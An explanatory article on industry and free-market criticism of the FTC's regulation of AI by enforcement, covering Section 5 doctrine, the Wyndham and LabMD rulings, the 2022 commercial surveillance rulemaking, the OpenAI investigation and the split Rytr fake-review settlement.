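# Industry and free-market criticism of FTC regulation of AI by enforcement

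## How the FTC makes policy through cases, and what the critics object to

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the United States, and it also enforces antitrust law. Congress created it in 1914 and has never given it a statute on artificial intelligence. The agency polices AI companies with Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices that covers a furniture shop as much as the maker of a chatbot. (Section 5 also bans unfair methods of competition, but that is a separate power, closer to antitrust.)

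Under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, the agency used Section 5 against a range of AI products. It obtained an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition, and in September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against deceptive AI schemes. Trade groups and free-market think tanks called this regulation by enforcement, meaning that the agency sets policy for a whole industry through investigations and settlements instead of published rules. The dispute covers a data rulemaking that the FTC opened in 2022, its 2023 investigation of OpenAI, a settlement with the AI writing company Rytr and, after Khan left, a 2026 policy statement on accuracy. The strength of the criticism depends on what Section 5 already permits and on how a case moves through the agency.

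### Deception and unfairness

The FTC (2025), in an overview of its powers, defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. A statement or omission is material if it matters to the consumer's choice. In a typical complaint from 2024, the FTC alleged that a business called FBA Machine promised people enormous earnings from AI-powered online stores, and that its customers lost money and went into debt.

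Unfairness reaches further, and it has a more troubled history. From 1964 the FTC asked, among other things, whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous, and in 1978 it tried to use that idea to ban all advertising to children. Congress cut off the agency's funding and shut it down for several days. In 1980 the commissioners sent two senators a letter that narrowed the doctrine, and in 1994 Congress wrote the core of that letter into law. The test now stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, at section 45(n), as a limit on the agency. The FTC has no authority to call a practice unfair, in a case or in a rule, unless the practice meets three conditions:

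- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC's 1980 letter explains how the commissioners understood each condition. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, though a small harm to a great many people can qualify. Hurt feelings ordinarily do not qualify. On avoidability, the commissioners expected consumers to protect themselves in most markets and planned to intervene only where a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. The Rite Aid case fits that pattern. The FTC alleged that the company's system led to false accusations of shoplifting, some against children, and a customer who walks into a pharmacy has no practical way to avoid a false match. In balancing costs and benefits, the commissioners promised to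 weigh a remedy's burdens on society, including weaker incentives to innovate. The legal test therefore already includes the critics' concern about innovation, at least on paper.

### From investigation to order

A consumer protection matter usually starts in private. FTC staff send the company a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena but can also require written answers to questions. A company that thinks the demand goes too far can ask for a narrower one, but it has to ask the Commission itself. A judge gets involved only if the company still refuses to comply and the FTC goes to court to enforce the demand.

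If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue an administrative complaint or go straight to federal court for an injunction. The company can fight a complaint before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the full Commission and after that to a federal court of appeals. Or it can sign a consent agreement, in which it accepts a binding order, usually without admitting liability, and gives up its right to have a court review that order. After the two sides have settled the terms, the FTC takes public comments for thirty days and then decides whether to make the order final.

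A consent order matters because a first violation of Section 5 ordinarily carries no civil penalty, while a breach of a final order does. The U.S. Code sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $41,484 by 2018, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. Orders often last twenty years. In effect, a consent order turns a broad standard into specific duties for one company, which can face civil penalties for breaching any of them.

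A trade regulation rule binds everyone in the market, and Congress made such rules hard to write. Since 1975, the FTC has been able to make rules on unfair or deceptive practices under its own Act only through Section 18. The agency must have reason to believe that the unlawful practices are prevalent, define them specifically, and offer informal hearings where interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine. Most federal agencies can make rules without such hearings. Once a rule is in force, the FTC can seek penalties from any company that knew, or plainly should have known, that it was breaking the rule.

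### The critics

NetChoice is a trade association of large internet companies whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta. Taske (2023), in *Comment of NetChoice on FY 2024 Federal Trade Commission Budget*, told a House committee that Khan had brought the agency into a crisis of legitimacy. He complained that she would not recuse herself from matters involving Meta and Amazon, that the FTC kept counting a departed commissioner's votes, and that businesses could no longer predict whom it would pursue. His comment, which does not mention AI, urged Congress to refuse the budget increase she had requested.

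The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, represents companies far outside the technology industry. Its objections predate Khan's chairmanship. It filed a brief against the FTC in the data-security case that produced the leading appellate ruling on this subject in 2015. The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank with no member companies to represent. Its technology scholars generally prefer to let firms launch products and to deal with harms afterwards under existing law, so in principle they favor enforcement, even if they object to a particular case.

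Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group founded in 2021 and funded by technology companies, differs politically from NetChoice and describes itself as centre-left. Its position can't be inferred from NetChoice's, because a centre-left group can oppose one of Khan's legal theories and still want an active consumer protection agency.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from outside these four groups. In *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI*, a speech she gave as a Republican commissioner, Holyoak (2024) accused the FTC of "backdoor rulemaking", exceeding its powers and putting innovation at risk. She also supported bringing cases against AI-powered fraud and false claims about AI, and had voted for the case against FBA Machine.

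### Three separate claims

Those three accusations are the ones that run through the whole dispute, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One objection is that the FTC made rules for AI without rulemaking. Szóka and Jung (2024) complained in *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for the technology think tank, that a business trying to learn the agency's policy had to read more than two hundred items on its website. Some of these were inconsistent with each other. The Rite Aid press release refers to AI facial recognition, for example, while the complaint never mentions artificial intelligence. Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because the FTC's own list of its AI work under Khan includes a final rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, a proposed rule against impersonating individuals, and changes to its telemarketing rule aimed at AI robocalls. But none of these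 sets general duties for companies that build or deploy AI, so a narrower version of the objection holds.

Another objection is that Congress never authorized what the FTC did. Holyoak said that she would vigorously enforce "AI rules of the road" if Congress passed them, but that until then the Commission should not invent them. Whether she is right depends on the reach of Section 5, and one can judge that only by examining each of the FTC's legal theories separately.

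The last objection is that enforcement chilled innovation because companies gave up lawful products when they feared an FTC case. This is plausible, but neither Taske nor Holyoak supports it by naming an AI product that a company shelved for this reason.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) argues that vague standards leave companies unable to tell what is legal and that competition suffers as a result. It concerns the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, whereas the AI cases rest on the other power in Section 5, over unfair or deceptive practices. The Chamber's main complaint is that no statute defines "unfair methods of competition", and it concedes in passing that unfair or deceptive practices are different in this respect. Its argument about vagueness therefore does not apply to the AI cases as it stands, but its points about settlements, discussed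 below, do.

In the paper, the Chamber also asks the FTC to publish specific, non-binding guidance after public comment, rather than make rules. Heather, also writing for the Chamber, argued that the agency has no power to make competition rules and has a history of overreach when it tries. Szóka and Jung wanted a policy statement with worked examples, and Holyoak objected to formal rules too where the FTC had not shown that the unlawful practice was prevalent. Read charitably, these critics want warning and a chance to comment, and care less about the legal form, though a reader might suspect that they would dislike anything the FTC did.

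### Case-by-case policy in the courts

The Supreme Court decided the basic question against the critics' side in 1947, when it held in *SEC v. Chenery* that an agency may make policy one case at a time. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them benefit from the purchases, although no rule forbade buying the stock. The Court upheld the order. It thought agencies should work through rules as far as possible, but it left the choice mostly to the agency because some problems can't be foreseen.

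Congress had reasoned similarly about the FTC. In 1914 a Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices it meant to ban, but gave up because it thought businesses could always invent more.

The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) applied this thinking to a new technology. Hackers broke into the hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card data on more than 619,000 customers, causing at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text and that one system used "micros" as both its user name and its password. Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that nobody had told it what security the law required, but the court rejected both arguments. The law firm Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement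 Authority* (2015) explained that the agency could bring such cases without first issuing rules on adequate security.

Wyndham argued that the FTC lacked a general power over cybersecurity because Congress had later passed statutes on particular kinds of data and had failed to pass cybersecurity bills. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the statutes added to existing law, for example by ordering the FTC to write rules, and that failed bills are poor evidence of what an older law means. Their reasoning makes it hard to argue that Section 5 cannot apply to AI merely because Congress has not passed an AI law.

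The other part concerns fair notice, the constitutional principle that the government may not punish people under a law too vague to follow. *Caveat Vendor*, a commentary by another law firm, Paul Hastings, quotes a passage in which the judges asked whether Wyndham had notice of what the statute requires, not of the FTC's interpretation. That standard is easy to meet for a civil law on business conduct. But the facts were extreme, since Wyndham had been hacked three times by similar methods and could hardly claim surprise. The developer of a new kind of model with no record of harm would have a better argument.

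The critics' best result came three years later, in the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). A music-sharing program on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The judges vacated the order because it did not require LabMD to stop any specific practice. If the FTC later sought penalties and two equally qualified experts disagreed about what a reasonable program contains, the order would give a court no basis for choosing between them.

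The LabMD ruling concerned the order, not the FTC's power to proceed by cases. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's conduct was unfair. It described litigation as one of the FTC's two ordinary ways of working, and said that once a tribunal has found a practice unfair, the finding operates much as a rule does. The court did help the critics' argument about authority by saying that an unfair practice must offend a policy already present in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The 1980 letter had allowed the FTC to act on convincing evidence of injury alone. In LabMD's case the law of negligence supplied the policy, and it would probably do so for many AI harms.

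### Why settlements are the harder question

*Chenery*, *Wyndham* and *LabMD* reached court because a party refused to settle, which is unusual. The FTC began bringing data-security cases in 2005, and the vast majority ended in settlement, according to the Third Circuit.

*Chenery* supports these settlements less than it first appears to, because the Supreme Court in that case reviewed a reasoned agency decision. With a consent order, the FTC alleges a theory and the company signs, but no judge decides whether the theory meets the three conditions in section 45(n). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that the legal positions in competition settlements may go beyond anything a court would approve, and that they set no precedent. The same is true of consumer protection settlements. A court would also be less inclined than it once was to accept the FTC's reading of the statute, because in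 *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

Yet settled cases do affect other companies. The Third Circuit relied partly on FTC complaints against other businesses, in cases that ended in consent decrees, when it found that Wyndham had fair notice. A legal theory that no court has tested can therefore help show that the next company had warning.

The FTC's defenders can reply to the broader charge that a company that thinks the theory is wrong can refuse to sign, as LabMD did, and win. A consent order also binds only the company that signed it. The U.S. Code lets the agency seek penalties from others who knowingly do what it has already condemned in a litigated case, but in 1994 Congress expressly excluded consent orders from that provision. Holyoak's charge of backdoor rulemaking was about this provision. The FTC had mailed stock notices of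 old decisions, some from the 1940s, to hundreds of companies at a time, and then treated receipt of the notice as proof that a company knew its own, quite different conduct was illegal. If she is right, the agency was applying the statute too broadly. But the notices rested on litigated decisions, so they do not show that a settlement with one AI company binds the others.

Some companies are better able than others to refuse a settlement. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD in August 2013. The administrative law judge ruled for the company, the commissioners overruled him, and the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order in 2018, by which time LabMD had gone out of business. A large AI developer could pay for five years of litigation, but a start-up with one product would probably settle.

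## The 2022 data rulemaking and the 2023 OpenAI investigation

In August 2022 the FTC began the formal rulemaking process that its critics accused it of avoiding. It published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a step in which an agency asks for evidence and ideas before drafting a rule. The notice covered "commercial surveillance", which the FTC defined broadly enough to include most of what a company does with information about its customers. Eleven months later the agency sent OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a compulsory demand for information. Critics objected that the rulemaking was too general and that the demand singled out one company without clear authority. Whether those objections are consistent depends on what the FTC asked for in each case.

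### What the FTC asked about algorithms

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) is a list of 95 questions with a long introduction. Twenty of the questions concern automated decisions and discrimination. The FTC asked how common algorithmic error is, whether companies should have to certify that their systems meet accuracy standards, and who would write those standards. Its most far-reaching question was whether new rules should forbid or limit the development, design and use of automated systems whose outcomes violate Section 5. It also asked whether such rules should apply "economy-wide" or only in some sectors.

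On discrimination, the FTC cited reports that some employers' systems had learned to favor men, and that lenders who considered education might disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. It noted that a system can produce unequal results even without data on race or sex. So it asked whether to bar any system that discriminates, whatever data or process produced the result, and whether to protect groups that existing law doesn't, such as homeless people.

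A surprising number of the questions concerned the agency's own limits. The FTC asked whether its unfairness power could support antidiscrimination rules and whether the First Amendment would bar them. It also asked whether a rule would impede innovation or entrench dominant companies, and whether it should pursue one at all. Asking about innovation is not the same as giving it proper weight, but the FTC had not yet imposed any duties.

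### The major questions objection

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) asked the FTC to halt the proceeding. The Chamber relied mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine that summer in *West Virginia v. EPA*, rejecting the idea that Congress had implicitly left it to the Environmental Protection Agency to decide how Americans get their energy.

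The Chamber argued that a rule on data and algorithms would be just as sweeping, since every company uses data to make decisions. Congress had authorized privacy rules for children under 13, health records and financial information, but had never passed a general privacy law. In 2000 the FTC had reported that it lacked authority to make firms adopt information practice policies, except on websites aimed at children.

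The Chamber also quoted Khan's statement that she hoped Congress would pass a strong privacy law, in which case the FTC would reassess whether to continue. The Chamber took this as an admission that Congress had not authorized the rule. That inference is weak, because an official can believe she has a power and still want a better statute.

The report from 2000 is more awkward for the FTC. Wyndham had relied on it too, and the Third Circuit replied that such policies would protect consumers from far more than the substantial injury that Section 5 typically covers. That reasoning allowed the FTC to keep bringing data-security cases, but it also suggests that a rule on nearly everything companies do with data would have been harder to defend than a case against a hotel company that was hacked.

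NetChoice made a similar argument at the FTC's public forum in September 2022. In *Major Concerns with the Proposed Rulemaking on "Commercial Surveillance and Data Security"*, Huddleston (2022) warned that a rule without a specific grant of authority would probably be challenged in court. She also thought the word "surveillance" vilified harmless practices, such as a website remembering a visitor's preferences. She said that before going further, the FTC should estimate what low- and middle-income families would lose if targeted advertising paid for less of the internet.

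The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington, defended the rulemaking at length in *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022), which starts from the FTC's power under Section 18 to write rules against unfair practices. The Chamber acknowledges in its letter that Congress gave the FTC explicit power to make rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency therefore had clear authority, and the dispute was over how much that authority covered.

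EPIC's proposals show how far supporters hoped to extend the FTC's unfairness authority. EPIC wanted the FTC to treat automated decision-making as unfair unless a company had already shown that its system works, gives accurate results and has no improper bias. It also wanted "substantial injury" to include any nontrivial harm to a person's well-being, and argued that the 1980 letter was wrong to exclude emotional harm. A rule against false claims of accuracy would have fitted comfortably within Section 5, but EPIC's version would have made a huge range of companies prove in advance that their software was fair. A court applying *West Virginia* might well have required clear authorization from Congress for such a rule.

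The Chamber's procedural objections were in some ways stronger. At this stage Section 18 requires the agency to briefly describe its area of inquiry, its objectives and the alternatives it is considering. The Chamber complained that 95 questions on almost every business use of data gave the public nothing definite to comment on, whereas earlier trade rules had dealt with particular industries, such as funeral homes. The FTC had said it was wary of committing to any approach before it heard from the public. This was reasonable for an agency still gathering evidence, but it left companies unsure what the agency would propose.

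The Chamber further argued that the FTC could not show that unlawful practices were prevalent if it had decided very few cases on privacy and algorithms. On this view, the FTC would in practice have to bring many cases before it could write a rule. EPIC disagreed because the statute also lets the FTC rely on other information that indicates a widespread pattern, and it thought academic research and news reports would help provide that information.

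The FTC never proposed a text, so no court had to decide who was right. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance three years after the notice. In January 2026 the head of its consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 omits the rule. This is not a formal withdrawal, but the agency seems to have abandoned the project.

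### The demand to OpenAI

On July 13, 2023, The Washington Post published a redacted copy of a leaked civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Such investigations are normally confidential, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* points out. An FTC spokesperson declined to comment, Fortune (2023) reported.

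In its 20-page demand, the FTC asked whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices on privacy or data security, or in relation to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2023). The FTC was therefore interested in the chatbot's statements about people as well as OpenAI's handling of their data.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, immediately objected on Twitter. He called the demand a "nastygram", meaning a letter in which an agency asks probing questions and hints at unspecified future punishment, and predicted a good deal of "regulation-by-intimidation through implicit threats of undefined action". The institute's *FTC investigates OpenAI over inaccurate information from ChatGPT* reproduces his comments.

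The label doesn't quite fit, because a civil investigative demand is a formal legal instrument with a stated subject and known possible consequences. Mintz expected that the FTC might allege a violation of Section 5 and obtain a consent decree. Informal pressure leaves a company with nothing to challenge, but OpenAI could contest the demand, first before the Commission and then in court.

Thierer was right, though, that an investigation can influence companies before anyone has proved anything. ArentFox Schiff wrote that the FTC's handling of the matter could set new consumer protection guardrails for generative AI, and law firms write such notes to tell clients what to prepare for. The leak made this worse because other developers could read the FTC's questions and guess at its views without any finding or explanation from the agency.

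The most detailed criticism came from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. In *The FTC Should Not Treat OpenAI Like Public Enemy No. 1*, Prabhakar traced the investigation to a data breach and a defamation lawsuit and considered it disproportionate to both. The breach affected 1.2 percent of active subscribers to ChatGPT's paid version and exposed only partial payment details. A bug in open-source software that OpenAI did not maintain caused the breach, and the company fixed the bug the same day.

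Yet the FTC asked for the names and credentials of everyone who had worked on OpenAI's models, all related contracts since 2017 and a detailed account of how the company retrains a model. Prabhakar called this a fishing expedition. The complaint that these demands were disproportionate is persuasive for the breach but less so for false statements about people, because a one-day fix to a payment bug has no bearing on how often the chatbot invents facts.

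*Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued more broadly that the online services of the past two decades had done more good than harm and that anyone who disagreed was free not to use them. The second point bears on the avoidability condition in the unfairness test. But according to Fortune, the FTC was also looking into OpenAI's scraping of public data. Staying away from ChatGPT does not prevent that scraping, nor does it stop the chatbot from falsely describing a person to other users.

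Khan defended the FTC's authority by arguing that existing law has no exemption for AI. In April 2023 she said the FTC could already regulate AI applications, a statement the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes with disapproval. Her general position is hard to dispute after the *Wyndham* ruling, but some members of Congress did dispute it. In September 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) released a letter whose author accused the FTC of planning to police AI aggressively without explicit authorization.

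At a hearing that Prabhakar describes, Dan Bishop, a Republican congressman, asked Khan why the FTC was involved in libel and defamation, which are usually matters for state law. Khan replied that the agency was not concerned with libel as such. It wanted to know whether the misuse of private information in AI training could count as fraud or deception.

Her reply fits the privacy half of the demand better than the other half, which explicitly mentions reputational harm. There is some precedent for treating such harm as an injury under Section 5. Baumohl and colleagues cite a case against LoanPointe, a payday lender that disclosed borrowers' debts to their employers. A federal court counted the embarrassment and the risk of losing a job as substantial injury. But those victims were the lender's customers, while a person whom ChatGPT defames may never have used it. The FTC reads "consumer"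 broadly and might have won the argument that the term covers such people. It would have had an easier case if it could show that OpenAI misled users about how far they could trust ChatGPT's answers.

None of this reached a judge, and a demand for information is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The outcome remains unclear. In March 2025, Wayne asked the agency for its investigative file and any final reports on the company (*FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, 2025), and the posted correspondence shows an acknowledgment but no findings. The FTC's demand also imposed no duty on other developers. Of the critics' three claims, the one about rulemaking by other means therefore fits this episode least well.

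### Opposing rules and opposing cases

In 2022 NetChoice told the FTC that, instead of writing rules, it should work out how to "use its existing tools to go after bad actors", according to comments quoted in MediaPost's *Tech Industry Urges FTC To Avoid Privacy Rules, Touts Benefits Of Data*. NetChoice's examples of proper enforcement included cases against companies that had suffered data breaches because of inadequate security. Free-market critics called the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI overreach, although it was partly about a data breach.

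Other organizations made the objections to the OpenAI demand, so the apparent inconsistency can't be attributed to NetChoice. Thierer is a better test of consistency because he has addressed both sides of the question.

In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024, Thierer opposed a new regulatory structure for AI and pointed to agencies' existing powers, including the law on unfair and deceptive practices. He expected existing consumer protection and anti-fraud laws to be among the most important tools for AI enforcement, and acknowledged that agencies might need more resources to use them. But he objected to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, partly because it pushed the FTC to police the AI market more aggressively. He thought this could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never expressly authorized.

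The two positions can be partly reconciled. Thierer wants regulators to judge AI systems by their outputs, or what they do in the world, and to leave their inputs and internal processes alone. Much of the OpenAI demand concerned inputs and processes. Someone could therefore consistently support a case against a company that lies about its chatbot and oppose a demand for six years of contracts.

Investigators often need information about a model's inputs. If the FTC suspects that a company misused personal data in training a model, it has to ask what data the company used. Huddleston wanted the agency to focus on "clear cases of bad actors and actual consumer harm", but the FTC can't always tell whether a case is clear before investigating. A critic who accepts only cases in which the harm is already obvious is defending fraud enforcement, a respectable position but a much narrower one than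 support for case-by-case enforcement.

The Chamber's argument about prevalence makes the problem worse. If the FTC needs a record of cases before it can write a rule, and critics resist the investigations that would produce those cases, the agency can do very little about AI harms that fall short of fraud. This is true even if no single group holds both views. Some critics would probably accept that result, since they want Congress to decide. In a NetChoice press release, Huddleston urged the FTC to wait for guidance from lawmakers, who were then considering privacy bills.

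NetChoice has at least kept to one of its standards since then. In September 2026 it asked the FTC to withdraw a proposal on personalized pricing. MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports that NetChoice thought the agency lacked evidence of a problem widespread enough to justify an economy-wide enforcement policy. The Chamber had made a similar argument about prevalence in 2022. NetChoice's objection suggests that it cares more about the breadth of a policy than about whether the FTC calls it a rule.

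### Did the FTC chill innovation?

Critics of both episodes predicted harm to innovation. NetChoice said that new rules might deter it, and the Chamber warned that many free online services would move behind paywalls. Prabhakar thought that the demand would likely stifle innovation at OpenAI and that similar start-ups would soon hire more lawyers relative to engineers. The rule that NetChoice and the Chamber warned about never came into force.

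The Chamber's letter contains figures, but they measure other things. In one survey, 80 percent of small businesses agreed that losing access to data would harm their operations, which is a measure of what owners expected. The Chamber also cited an estimate that different privacy laws in all fifty states could cost the economy a trillion dollars over ten years, and argued that an FTC rule would add another layer to those laws. It also quoted a forecast that AI would add $3.7 trillion to North American output by 2030, but did not estimate how much of this a rule would put at risk.

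Thierer noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, said that it was hard to name a European one, and blamed Europe's heavy-handed regulation. Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets and its many languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation. Even a careful study of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, would measure the effect of a broad statute that binds most organizations handling personal data. Its results would be relevant to the rule that the FTC considered in 2022, but much less relevant to a demand sent to one company.

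Other parts of Thierer's testimony weaken the case for a chilling effect. He told Congress that American rivals to ChatGPT had followed quickly and that foreign countries were wondering how the United States had raced ahead again. By then the OpenAI demand had been public for months. The industry might have grown even faster without it, but any chilling effect was too small to keep Thierer from describing the industry as an American success.

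The FTC itself now argues that one of its policies deters innovation. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the agency announced that it was rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, such as facial images. It said that the policy statement prevents companies from innovating because they fear accusations that their technology has a disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups. The agency gave no data and named no company that had held back a product.

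A proper test would compare companies that had reason to fear the FTC with similar companies that had less. A researcher could count product launches, withdrawn features and funding rounds before and after the demand leaked in July 2023, both for start-ups that sold chatbots to the public and for start-ups that sold similar models to businesses for internal use. The second group had less to fear from a consumer protection case. If the two groups grew at similar rates before the leak and diverged afterwards, the demand might be the reason.

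Even then, 2023 would be a difficult year to study. Investors were investing heavily in generative AI, and the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI and other developers eight days after the leak. The researcher would also have to separate lawful products from unlawful ones, because only the loss of lawful products counts as a chilling effect. If a company read about the OpenAI investigation and dropped a false claim about its chatbot's accuracy, the law worked as intended. An internal memo in which lawyers advised a company to shelve a lawful feature because of the OpenAI demand would be better evidence than a forecast, but neither Prabhakar nor Thierer produces such a memo.

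## The Rytr settlement and its reversal

The Rytr case is probably the critics' best example. The FTC questioned OpenAI but never published a legal conclusion about it. With Rytr, a much smaller company that sells an AI writing assistant, the agency took a position on what the law forbids, then decided fifteen months later that the position was wrong.

### A tool that wrote reviews

Rytr's users choose from 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots, and the software drafts the text. From April 2021, one of these was "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a title or some keywords, and received up to three drafts to copy. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited text of every kind.

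Rytr's draft reviews contained details that users had not supplied. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software wrote a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. When another user requested a review of a roofing company, the software wrote it as "a roofer by trade" who had used the firm for over two years.

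The FTC counted 630 Rytr subscribers who had each generated more than 100 reviews, 114 who had generated more than 1,000 and 24 who had generated more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month.

The FTC announced the case on September 25, 2024, as one of five in Operation AI Comply. The other four were more conventional. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The remaining three, against FBA Machine, Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders, concerned earnings claims. All five commissioners voted for those four cases but split 3–2 on Rytr, with the two Republicans, Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson,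 voting against.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final on December 16, 2024, required no payment. It barred Rytr for twenty years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials, but Rytr could keep offering the other 42 uses.

### The two charges

The FTC's case against Rytr relied first on means and instrumentalities, the theory that a supplier violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The agency did not accuse Rytr itself of lying to anyone. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway because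 it had equipped the shops to defraud their customers.

The second charge was unfairness. The majority alleged that Rytr's service was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", causing shoppers to waste money and honest businesses to lose sales. It said readers could not protect themselves because the reviews looked genuine. The majority saw no benefits to offset this harm because, in its view, the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning at most a trivial one.

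Both charges depend heavily on the assertion that the tool was useful only for fraud. Such a tool would resemble a false wool label, but if honest people also used it, the FTC needed to show something more.

### What the dissenters argued

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) described two traditional forms of means and instrumentalities liability. In one, a company supplies a product that is deceptive in itself or useful only for breaking the law. For example, the FTC spent decades pursuing makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. In the other, a company writes misleading sales material that someone further down the chain repeats to consumers, as in a pyramid scheme.

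Ferguson thought Rytr's tool fitted neither form, because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would hold the supplier liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. He cited *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another firm. The clockmaker was liable because it knew the firm was using the name to fool buyers and did nothing to stop it.

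The FTC's recent conduct supported him. The agency had proposed a rule against impersonating businesses and government that would also have covered anyone who supplied the means. Commenters warned that this would catch suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The FTC removed the provision, and early in 2024 it proposed a new version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know of the impersonation. Six months later it charged Rytr without alleging that the company knew or had reason to know of any misuse by its customers.

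Ferguson also argued that on the majority's theory the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law. This comparison is weaker because Rytr's software, unlike a pencil, supplied false details itself, such as a dog's shinier coat. Someone therefore has to decide whether a draft is the company's statement or the user's, and the old cases about labels and lottery boards are little help. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, attributed the reviews to the users, who chose the tone and decided whether to edit or post them.

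Holyoak focused mainly on the unfairness charge. She objected that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews, although Rytr offered up to three versions to compare. She argued that a draft can be useful even if it doesn't match the user's experience. Someone who reads that a dog shampoo reduces shedding might remember that their own dog has been shedding more, and write that instead. People might also post honest reviews that they would otherwise never have written.

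Both dissenters stressed that the FTC had not identified a single false review that anyone had posted. The unfairness test doesn't require one, because it also covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, but the omission is a serious gap in the evidence. The FTC had the text of at least some drafts and could have searched review sites for matching passages. If its staff tried and found nothing, that would count against the charge, and if they never tried, the majority should have asked them to.

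The dissenters were less convincing about the bulk users. Ferguson did not discuss the subscriber counts, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume reviews "seem likely to have been fake if used". A company whose records show one customer generating 83,000 reviews of moving services arguably has reason to know how that customer is using its tool. The majority could have built a narrower case by alleging that Rytr knew or should have known about those accounts and kept serving them. Instead, it charged the company over the tool as a whole, which was harder to defend.

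### Who filed comments

The FTC (2024) replied to eight commenters before making the order final, four who supported the settlement and four who opposed it. It named three of the opponents: the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The fourth was anonymous. TechNet called the case "overbroad", according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the R Street Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce are not among the seven commenters the agency named.

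SIIA (2024) largely adopted the dissenters' arguments. It added that this appeared to be the first time the FTC had used means and instrumentalities against a product that was neither deceptive in itself nor useful only for deception. The law firm Kelley Drye also called the agency's position new in the title of *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. But SIIA objected to the theory in this case, not to enforcement as such. It accepted the other four cases in the sweep as well within Section 5 and applauded the agency's attention to AI.

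SIIA warned of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry. It could not see how the review generator differed from Rytr's other uses, since anyone could write a fake review with the "Email" function. The order addresses this by applying only to services that a company dedicates to reviews or advertises for that purpose. A lawyer could apply that distinction, although it would not stop someone determined to write fake reviews from using "Email" instead.

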